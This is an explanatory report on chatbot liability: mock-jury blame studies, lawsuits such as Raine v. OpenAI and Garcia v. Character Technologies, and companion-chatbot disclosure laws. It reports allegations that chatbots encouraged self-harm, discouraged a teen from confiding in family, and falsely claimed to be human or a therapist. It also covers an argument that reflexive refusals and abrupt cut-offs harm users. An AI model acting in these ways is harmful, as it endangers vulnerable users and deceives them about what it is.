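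The study could also hardly test what happens when people think an AI has feelings, because two-thirds of participants gave the lowest possible rating on both questions about experience. Participants had also just learned a legal definition of fault, which may have made them rely less on their intuitions about minds. Real jurors receive instructions on the law too, so a weak link might be more typical of a courtroom than the stronger one in Joo's study.

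### Blame leakage

The law does not let a jury assign fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot pay anyone. In the second round, Nguyen and colleagues explained this and asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. Their reference point is that the company would take over the AI's share, as an employer generally answers for an employee's mistakes at work, though they do not insist that this is always right. They call any shift of the AI's fault to the victim or the user "blame leakage".

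Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript. They gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they then dealt with the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror B spread it among all three | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Juror C took fault off the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

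Juror A's answer shows no leakage. Juror B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility", and kept the three parties' shares in the same proportions as before, which means dividing each share by the 85% that did not belong to the AI. The company's 40%, for example, becomes 40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47%. Compared with Juror A's answer, 8 points have leaked to the victim and the user, even though Juror B has not changed their view of how the three parties compare.

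Juror C has changed that view. Rescaling the shares proportionally would have left the victim with about 12% of the fault, but Juror C gave the victim 25%. The company received less fault than before, even though the chatbot it had offered to the public could no longer be assigned any.

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. If the company should take all of that fault, as Juror A decided, blame leaked in 73% of these judgments. It went to the user alone in 31 judgments, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If proportional rescaling is fair, as in Juror B's answer, the share with leaked blame falls to 27%. The lower figure matters because American courts and statutes often use proportional rescaling when one party cannot pay. It also means that in most of these judgments, participants did not single out the victim or the user for extra blame.

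Some of the shifts may not have been caused by removing the AI. People can change their minds when they answer a question twice, and no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers. About a quarter of the 97 judgments concerned the fake kidnapping or the weight-loss plan, where the company had not contributed to the harm, so a juror could reasonably refuse to give the company the AI's share.

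Nguyen and colleagues connect leakage to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb too much of the responsibility when the system fails. Leakage to the user fits this description well, but leakage to the victim goes beyond it, because the victim in these four lawsuits had not been operating the AI.

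### What leakage costs a victim

A few percentage points of fault can make a large difference to a victim's compensation, depending on the law that applies. Under comparative negligence, compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault, while under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

Other rules determine who bears the loss when one defendant cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its share, so the victim loses whatever that defendant owed. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant that is at least partly at fault. The table applies these rules to the $100,000 loss.

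| | Juror A (10/55/35) | Juror B (12/47/41) | Juror C (25/30/45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, and both defendants can pay | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative negligence with proportionate liability, and the user cannot pay | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability, and the user cannot pay | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |

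If both defendants can pay, the victim gets $15,000 less under Juror C's division of fault than under Juror A's. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the difference grows to $25,000, because the victim can't collect the extra share that Juror C assigns to the user. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect that share from the company, but it wouldn't make up for the extra fault Juror C assigns to the victim.

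Contributory negligence bars the claim in all three columns because even Juror A thought the victim 10% at fault. Under that rule, leakage matters most when the juror at first considered the victim blameless.

In many real chatbot cases, the user and the victim are the same person. Adding the user's and victim's shares of blame gives a rough idea of how leakage could affect such a person, though jurors judging one person might not add up what they would have given to two. The combined share would be 45% for Juror A, 53% for Juror B and 70% for Juror C. Some American states bar victims from compensation once they bear half the fault or more, so Juror A would award $55,000 there and the other two would award nothing.

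### Whether jurors adjust the fault to get the result they want

If jurors know that a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing, they might decide on 49%. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned some participants in the third round of the experiment to learn about a rule with such a cut-off and others to learn only about gradual rules. Everyone then divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed how much money would be paid.

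Participants who had learned about a cut-off crossed it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not. Nine of those 10 crossings helped the victim. Across all the rules, learning about a cut-off made participants about 4 percentage points more likely to decide on the side that favoured the victim, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points.

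Those who moved their percentages across a legal threshold rarely admitted that money had influenced them. One reduced the fault of the electronics shop's owner from 50% to 49%, which was enough to save the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, the level at which it would have to pay everyone's share, after assuming that it had promised to keep the data safe, though the story mentioned no such promise.

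Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to companies and users who are careless with generative AI, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. They accept that this could be hard on smaller companies. The rule would also do nothing when blame passes only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the judgments that blamed the AI. Their participants decided alone after reading a paragraph about each case, whereas real jurors hear from witnesses and lawyers and must reach a verdict together.

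### Blaming people for how they use AI

People sometimes blame those harmed by AI for trusting or misusing it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people chatbot replies designed to illustrate manipulation, such as exaggerated agreement and prying questions. Participants variously held the company, the model or the user responsible, and often considered the responsibility shared or unclear.

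The weight-loss case shows how a warning might add to the victim's blame. The AI's plan told anyone with a kidney condition to consult a doctor first, but the victim didn't, even though he knew he had one. When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI, they gave him 64% of it on average, although the researchers had written the story to suggest about 50%. One participant stressed that he had "ignored the warning to see a DR". A chatbot company that tells users to check with a professional might benefit from the same reasoning.

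Every version of the story included the warning, so we can't tell how much difference it made. The victim had also kept his condition from the friend who suggested fasting. In the data-loss case, participants assigned the victim 41% of the blame, less than the 50% the researchers had expected, even though he had ignored two emails recommending backups. Blame therefore didn't depend only on whether the victim had ignored advice.

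In research on older kinds of lawsuit, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, Valerie Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also more suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured. Jurors could therefore hold a chatbot company to a high standard and still doubt the person suing it.

Professionals may be blamed for not trusting AI enough. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Lawyers, by contrast, have got into trouble for accepting what a chatbot wrote. After something goes wrong, people may easily think the user should have known when to trust the machine, whichever choice the user made.

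### Public opinion on chatbots and suicide

The litigation consultancy DOAR (2026) surveyed 1,010 Americans who were eligible for jury service. Two-thirds thought companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. More than three-quarters supported safety measures such as giving users a crisis line number or passing worrying conversations to a human reviewer.

We cannot tell from these answers how the same people would vote on a jury. The question about responsibility assumed that the chatbot had played a role, which the two sides in a lawsuit often dispute. Respondents could also hold a company responsible without thinking it was mostly at fault, whereas participants in the mock-jury experiment had to weigh the company's conduct against everyone else's.

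Older people were more likely than younger people to hold the company responsible, and people who used AI regularly or knew more about it were less likely to. Younger people also tend to use AI more, so the differences by age and by AI use may partly overlap. Regular users might see a chatbot as a tool that the user controls, or they might like the products and want to keep them. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, but they matter to lawyers choosing a jury. DOAR advises lawyers on such questions, so it has a commercial interest in showing that jurors' attitudes differ.

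### The victim's own beliefs

None of these experiments varied what the victim believed about the chatbot, so they don't show whether mock jurors would sympathize more with a victim who saw it as a friend than with one who saw it as a tool.

Under the Path Model, the victim's belief could raise or lower the blame he receives, and the model does not clearly predict which. One juror might blame a lonely man less because he sincerely trusted a chatbot as a friend and so had less capacity to protect himself, while another might blame him more because any adult has an obligation to know that a chatbot is software. If the company had advertised the chatbot as a caring companion, either juror might find the man's belief more reasonable and decide that the company had a greater obligation to prevent the harm.

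Researchers could test this by showing mock jurors cases with the same conversation and injury, changing only what the victim believed the chatbot was. They could separately vary how the company had described the product.

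## How courts use beliefs about chatbots

Unlike mock jurors, who can give a victim's beliefs as much weight as they like, courts have rules about whose beliefs matter. Courts often consider what an ordinary user would have expected, or what the company should have known about its users, instead of what the victim believed. Judges developed these rules for products such as cars and medicines and are only beginning to apply them to chatbots. Moen (2026) found in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records, that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. No such verdict appears to have followed by early December.

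### A wrong answer about a refund

The clearest decision about a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay. Moffatt then took the dispute to the tribunal.

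Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Treating the chatbot as an employee would not have helped Air Canada much either, since the airline would still have been responsible for the chatbot's mistakes.

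The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt's belief mattered because the customer had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt only had to believe that an airline's chatbot would know the airline's rules. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine may find it harder to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. The decision also doesn't bind American courts, where families have brought most of the lawsuits over deaths and injuries.

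### What an ordinary user expects

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. One way to prove a defect is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. This is called the consumer expectations test. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

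The ordinary consumer is hypothetical, so jurors have to decide what such a person would believe, largely from their own experience. Surveys could help either side. The Searchlight Institute poll found that many Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, which suggests that ordinary users don't expect it to make things up. But most users have noticed wrong answers, so a company could argue that everyone knows about the errors.

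A lawyer for the user would probably describe the chatbot as a friend or an expert, because people don't expect a caring friend to encourage self-harm or a competent adviser to invent a diagnosis. This argument works only if ordinary users see the chatbot that way, and the company's advertising could be good evidence that they do. The company would usually prefer to describe the chatbot as a tool with well-known limits. But that description could hurt its case if the tool is a homework aid, since parents don't expect homework software to discuss suicide with their child.

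As stories about harmful chatbots spread, ordinary users will expect less of them, so the test could make the same chatbot harder to call defective.

California courts use a second test when people can't judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Under this test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. Users' beliefs matter less here. A jury could find a design defective because the company could have made the chatbot end dangerous conversations sooner, even if no user had ever considered that possibility.

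### Warnings and obvious dangers

A company generally has to warn users about a danger that it knows or should know about and that ordinary users would not recognise. It does not have to warn them about an obvious danger, such as that a knife can cut.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI to wait for a related state case. He reasoned that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). A company might know that its chatbot can worsen a suicidal user's state of mind without knowing that it can encourage a user to attack someone.

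Whether a danger is obvious depends on how one describes the chatbot and the danger. It may be obvious that a computer program can give a wrong answer, but it is less obvious that a user who knows it is a program can still grow attached to it, or that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI publicly acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in this way. A notice that the user is talking to an AI does not warn of attachment or weakened safeguards.

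A lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, shows how families use this argument. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that it later acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. His father told reporters, "We felt that our son is totally safe", and said his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

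The father's lawyers may have to show that the danger was not obvious and that a warning would have changed what happened. His remarks address both points, but the second is very hard to know. Many of the adults Vecchione and colleagues interviewed recognised the risks of dependence and confided in chatbots anyway.

Lawyers also use "duty to warn" to mean a duty to alert other people that a user is dangerous. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). California's Supreme Court has held since 1976 that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients seriously threaten. Someone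 suing over an attack would therefore benefit if the court compared the chatbot to a therapist, while a company would prefer a comparison to a search engine.

Some families argue that a chatbot took on a professional's role, however it was labelled. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI replied to the former pastor Scott Winters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", but a court deciding whether it acted as one might care more about what it did than what it is.

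### Foreseeable misuse

Companies must also allow for some misuse of their products. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though the maker meant it for sitting. In these cases, courts look to what the company believed about its users, or at least what a sensible company would have believed.

In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the compensation by adding to the user's percentage of fault.

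A company that sells a chatbot as a companion would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people confiding in it. The argument is more plausible for a company that sells one for work and study, but it weakens as evidence accumulates that people who start with practical tasks go on to discuss their feelings. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it would have difficulty calling later conversations about suicide unforeseeable. For a death before that date, the question is what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time.

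### Suicide and the chain of causation

American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which broke the chain of causation between someone else's wrongdoing and the death. They have made exceptions when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does, or when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to understand or control what they were doing. Many courts also ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the suicide.

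The victim's state of mind matters for the second exception. If the victim had come to see the chatbot as the only one who understood them, or as an authority to trust over their own judgment, its encouragement could more plausibly have overwhelmed them. If they thought of it as a tool, the company could more easily argue that the software did not make the decision.

Calling the chatbot a friend doesn't necessarily help the family, though, because friends rarely have a legal duty to prevent a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that even pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man did not have the duty that a professional therapist might have. A company could use this case to argue that its chatbot was at most an untrained listener. The family could answer that the chatbot, unlike the pastors, was a commercial product, and that the company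 chose how it would respond to people in distress.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important American ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company on 22 October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. She alleged that the app had caused her son's death and that its characters had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Her complaint therefore described both friend and oracle beliefs, and she blamed the app's design for encouraging them.

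The defendants replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims, and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. In an order signed on 20 May 2025, she dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and let the remaining claims go ahead.

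According to Moen's summary of the order, Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged defects were missing age checks and missing tools for reporting problems. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

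Defects will be hard to distinguish from expression. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design, while a character's opinion about death looks more like expression. But suppose a company trains a chatbot to be affectionate, and it then tells a lonely teenager that nobody else understands him. The affection is a design decision, but it reaches the teenager as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a ruling that treated much of this as design, including a chatbot's default settings, its lack of safeguards and the ways it reinforces a user's behaviour.

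A company that argues its chatbot's replies are speech might want a court to see the chatbot as more than a tool, because it is more natural to call the replies speech if they resemble a novel or a conversation. This position is in tension with telling users that the chatbot is only software. The two are not contradictory, though, since courts protect what is written in a novel even though the novel is only paper and ink.

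The case never went to trial. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring the same claims again. The terms are not on the public docket. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused the boy's death, or what he believed about the character he was talking to. Lawyers can cite Conway's reasoning in later cases, but it is not evidence that Garcia's allegations were true.

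Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but did not say how much of the trouble came from lawsuits. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won an auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of its intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

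*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale because of concerns about children's chat histories. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

In bankruptcy, anyone who still has a claim against the company has to compete with its other creditors for limited money, so they might not be fully compensated even if a jury put all the blame on the company. This gives injured users a practical reason to also sue a wealthier business partner, as Garcia did with Google.

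### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it more than in anyone else. They allege that when he mentioned being close to his brother, ChatGPT replied that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was "still your friend".

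OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. The two documents give very different accounts of the same conversations:

| Issue | The parents' complaint | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How Adam used ChatGPT | A homework aid became his closest confidant because OpenAI designed it to build emotional dependence | He broke the terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards |
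| What ChatGPT did | It discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept the conversations going, although OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| What users should have known | OpenAI did not warn families about the risk of dependence | The terms tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth |
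| Why he died | ChatGPT's design made his death foreseeable | He had been at serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and said that people he had turned to had ignored him |

OpenAI argues that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. This argument treats ChatGPT as a tool with rules and makes the user responsible for following them.

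A company can foresee that users will break its rules. Teenagers often use websites without permission, and a suicidal person may well mention suicide to something they talk to every day. OpenAI's own account makes it harder to argue that such use was unforeseeable, because a chatbot that refers someone to help more than 100 times must have been built by people who expected such conversations. But defendants are allowed to plead inconsistent arguments, and the claim about safeguards is stronger than the one about age. If the evidence shows that Adam deliberately deceived ChatGPT to get a forbidden answer, a jury might assign him some of the fault even if OpenAI could have foreseen the deception.

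The two sides also disagree about the referrals. OpenAI sees them as evidence that the product tried to protect him. The parents could reply that someone who sees the same message 100 times learns to ignore it, and that a friend who knew this much would have stopped chatting and got help. A jury's view may depend on whether it judges ChatGPT as a tool that displayed the right notice or as a confidant that failed to act.

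The claim in OpenAI's answer that Adam was already at risk raises the causation problem that affects most of these cases. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT, but it may also have made him more susceptible to what ChatGPT wrote. The full chat history could help a jury decide between these accounts in a way that a few quotations chosen by either side cannot.

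### Where the OpenAI cases stand

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to group *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI in California's state courts, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Coordinated cases have one judge for the issues they share, but each family still has to prove its own case. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

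Users' ages could affect the arguments about belief. It may be reasonable to expect a 48-year-old to know that a chatbot can flatter its users, but not a 16-year-old. If OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT, a court could also consider what dangers a teenager would recognise.

According to The San Francisco Focal, there were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026, and they are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. He does not appear to have set a trial date for *Raine*. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, eight of them on one day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

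A central dispute before Schulman is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families say that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. Conway's order favours the families on this point, but a federal court's reading of Florida law does not bind a California judge. If OpenAI wins the point, the families can still argue negligence, but they would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

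### The Los Angeles social media verdict

No jury has yet decided a case like *Raine*. The closest verdict came in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a young Californian woman, said the design of social media sites had addicted her and caused anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance (Claims Journal (2025)). A New Mexico jury also found against a social media company that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

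The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence about real jurors than a survey or mock trial. The jurors heard witnesses, deliberated and concluded that companies could be to blame for how they designed a product, even though the plaintiff had chosen to keep using it. Lawyers suing chatbot companies similarly argue that a chatbot's warmth and readiness to keep talking encourage dependence.

The result may not carry over to chatbot cases. The judge had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs in that litigation could sue for negligence but not under strict product liability, so the verdict does not settle whether software counts as a product. The plaintiff could also describe her own experience, while in many chatbot cases the user has died by suicide and the jury has to decide whether that broke the chain of causation.

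Jurors can also separate a social media site's design from its content fairly easily, because endless scrolling and automatic playback work the same way whatever a video is about. In a chatbot case, jurors see the design mostly through what the chatbot writes, so a company can argue that the family is really complaining about speech.

Section 230 may also be less of an obstacle for people suing chatbot companies than for those suing social media companies. This federal law shields online services from many claims about what their users post, and Claims Journal expected the social media trials to test its limits. A chatbot's replies come from a system the company built, not from another user, so the company has a weaker claim to this protection, although courts have not settled the matter.

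People also have different beliefs about social media and chatbots. Most jurors have used social media, and few would think of Instagram itself as a friend or a doctor. They may find it easier to believe that someone got hooked on a feed than that someone trusted a chatbot with a decision about their life. Or they may find a chatbot that claimed to care about a child more disturbing than a feed.

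### Whether liability would make chatbots less helpful

Some lawyers worry that successful lawsuits, and laws that make it easier to sue, would harm the people they are meant to protect. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that a company cannot prevent every suicide among its users. If it risks a lawsuit whenever a user dies by suicide after talking to its chatbot, its safest policy is to give out a crisis line number at the first sign of sadness or end the conversation.

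Miers and Yeh think these responses can harm users. A user who is lonely but not suicidal may feel ashamed or dismissed, and stop talking about the problem. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear that someone will call the police. Others already know the number and want something else. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who felt rejected by a safety restriction, an example of the harm Miers and Yeh fear.

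Miers and Yeh also point to benefits that would be lost. In a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. In another, of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those said it was helpful. Miers and Yeh therefore want lawmakers to consider protecting companies from some lawsuits so that they will invest in better support.

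Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares the question of chatbot liability to the origin of Section 230. A court ruling in the 1990s made online services that moderated users' posts more vulnerable to lawsuits than services that did nothing, and Congress responded by protecting the services that moderated. Techdirt argues that chatbot companies need similar protection when they try to help. It adds that even clinicians often cannot predict who will die by suicide.

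The worry that liability could deter people from seeking help is older than chatbots. In *Nally*, the court feared that if untrained counsellors could be held liable, people might expect a counsellor to have them committed to hospital, and so stay away.

One reply is that the legal tests are narrower than this argument suggests. A family has to show that a defect, a missing warning or a lack of reasonable care caused the harm, not just that a conversation preceded a death. Under the test that weighs risks against benefits, a company could show that its chatbot helps far more people than it hurts, and a company that abruptly cut off a desperate user might have to defend that design too. This does not fully solve the problem, because companies may still act on fear of expensive lawsuits that they would eventually win.

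Another reply is that chatbot companies earn money when people keep talking, and without the threat of damages they have less reason to spend money on the rare conversations that go badly wrong. One reader told Techdirt that shops would withdraw a physical product that occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves, no matter how useful others found it. The comparison with Section 230 is also imperfect, because that law mainly protects companies from liability for other people's words.

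The evidence does not settle the argument. The benefits that Miers and Yeh cite are self-reported, and a person who found advice helpful may not have been better off for taking it. Within about two months of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI reported large improvements in how its models handled mental health emergencies. That is evidence against the idea that legal pressure only makes companies retreat, but the improvements may already have been under way, and OpenAI used its own grader to judge the replies.

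A compromise would protect companies only if they met conditions such as testing their chatbots on long conversations with distressed users and fixing the failures they found. Techdirt says legal protection for helpful support is compatible with stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and limiting designs that mimic humans. A company could then let its chatbot discuss a user's anxiety without fearing a lawsuit over every bad outcome, but it would not be protected if the chatbot told a child it was a therapist.

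## How regulators write beliefs about chatbots into rules

Regulators write rules in advance for millions of people whose beliefs they can't check, whereas courts usually look back at what happened to one user. Regulators first have to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is, because companions, general assistants and health products come with different duties. They also have to decide what to presume about users. For example, whether lawmakers require a notice that a chatbot isn't human depends on whether they think people may mistake it for one.

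### Which chatbots count as companions

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. New York's law depends on design rather than capability. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

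Suppose a woman uses ChatGPT for emails and spreadsheets at work and talks to it about her divorce at night. ChatGPT can meet some of her social needs, so California's SB 243 arguably applies. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns in *California companion chatbot bill* that the law could reach chatbots not designed purely for social use.

New York's law may not protect her. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the law's definition leaves out any system "used primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this describes ChatGPT, since most people use it for practical tasks. Her own use might be mainly emotional, but it is unclear whether "primarily" refers to one person's use or everyone's. OpenAI could also argue that she was responsible for making a friend of a product it designed as an assistant.

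If those arguments succeeded, New York's law would not entitle her to any reminders. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* shows that the law also requires companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service, but OpenAI would not have to have one. OpenAI might provide both anyway, but it would be free to stop. Many people could be in her position. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who used AI for company or emotional support used a general-purpose product, which a rule limited to dedicated companions would not cover.

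The rules for health products have a similar gap. The US Food and Drug Administration generally regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and judges that intention largely by the maker's claims. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant may therefore avoid those rules even if many users treat it as a doctor. The danger to a user like Scott Winters, who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms for months, depends on how he used the product rather than how the company described it.

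### When a user must learn that it is AI

The main rules differ in when they require a notice and in whom they protect.

| Rule | Chatbots covered | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Extra duties towards minors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Required if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human | A disclosure, then a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; limits on sexual content | In force since 1 January 2026 |
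| New York's companion law | AI companions | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours | None, because the duties are the same for all ages | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | AI systems intended to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No separate notice | Applicable from 2 August 2026 under the Act |
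| China's draft measures on human-like AI | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally | At first use, at each new login and when a user shows signs of dependence | A special mode for minors, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Draft published for comment in December 2025 |

New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires that every user of a covered product hear or read that they are not communicating with a human, regardless of what anyone believes. California's lawmakers began with a similar rule. A version of SB 243 summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee required a reminder for all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that.

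The final law requires less notice for adults than for minors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an adult must get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. The law therefore assumes that adults can usually tell they are talking to a chatbot, but that children may need to be reminded.

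The EU's test is similar to California's but describes the imagined user in more detail. A company need not tell users they are dealing with an AI if, in context, this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It would probably be obvious to a person who opens an app called ChatGPT, but may not be to someone who gets a friendly message on a dating site. Under the Act's preamble, companies should also take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is meant for them too.

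Nobody yet knows how courts will apply California's test. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain the test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they expect most people to know they are talking to a chatbot.

The reasonable-person test could miss people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who had cognitive difficulties and set out to meet the Meta persona "Big sis Billie". Because of those difficulties, showing that he was misled would not be enough. His lawyers would have to argue that a reasonable person would have been misled too, which is at least possible, because the chatbot wrote that it was real and gave him an address.

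New York's rule would have avoided that argument, but Meta had already put a notice at the top of the conversation, and the chatbot then contradicted it. A duty to answer truthfully would have suited his case better, since he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks.

### Three hours is a long time

Most users will never see a reminder that appears only after three hours, because few people use a chatbot for that long without stopping. Kirk and colleagues found that short daily conversations produced signs of attachment, so someone could grow attached to a chatbot without triggering the reminder.

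Reminders at three-hour intervals may be of some use, since the people who talk that long may be the ones in most trouble. But they can't do much to prevent the attachment that leads to such long sessions. China's draft addresses attachment more directly by adding a reminder when a user shows signs of dependence, along with a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. To send the dependence reminder, companies would have to detect dependence, which researchers struggle to measure.

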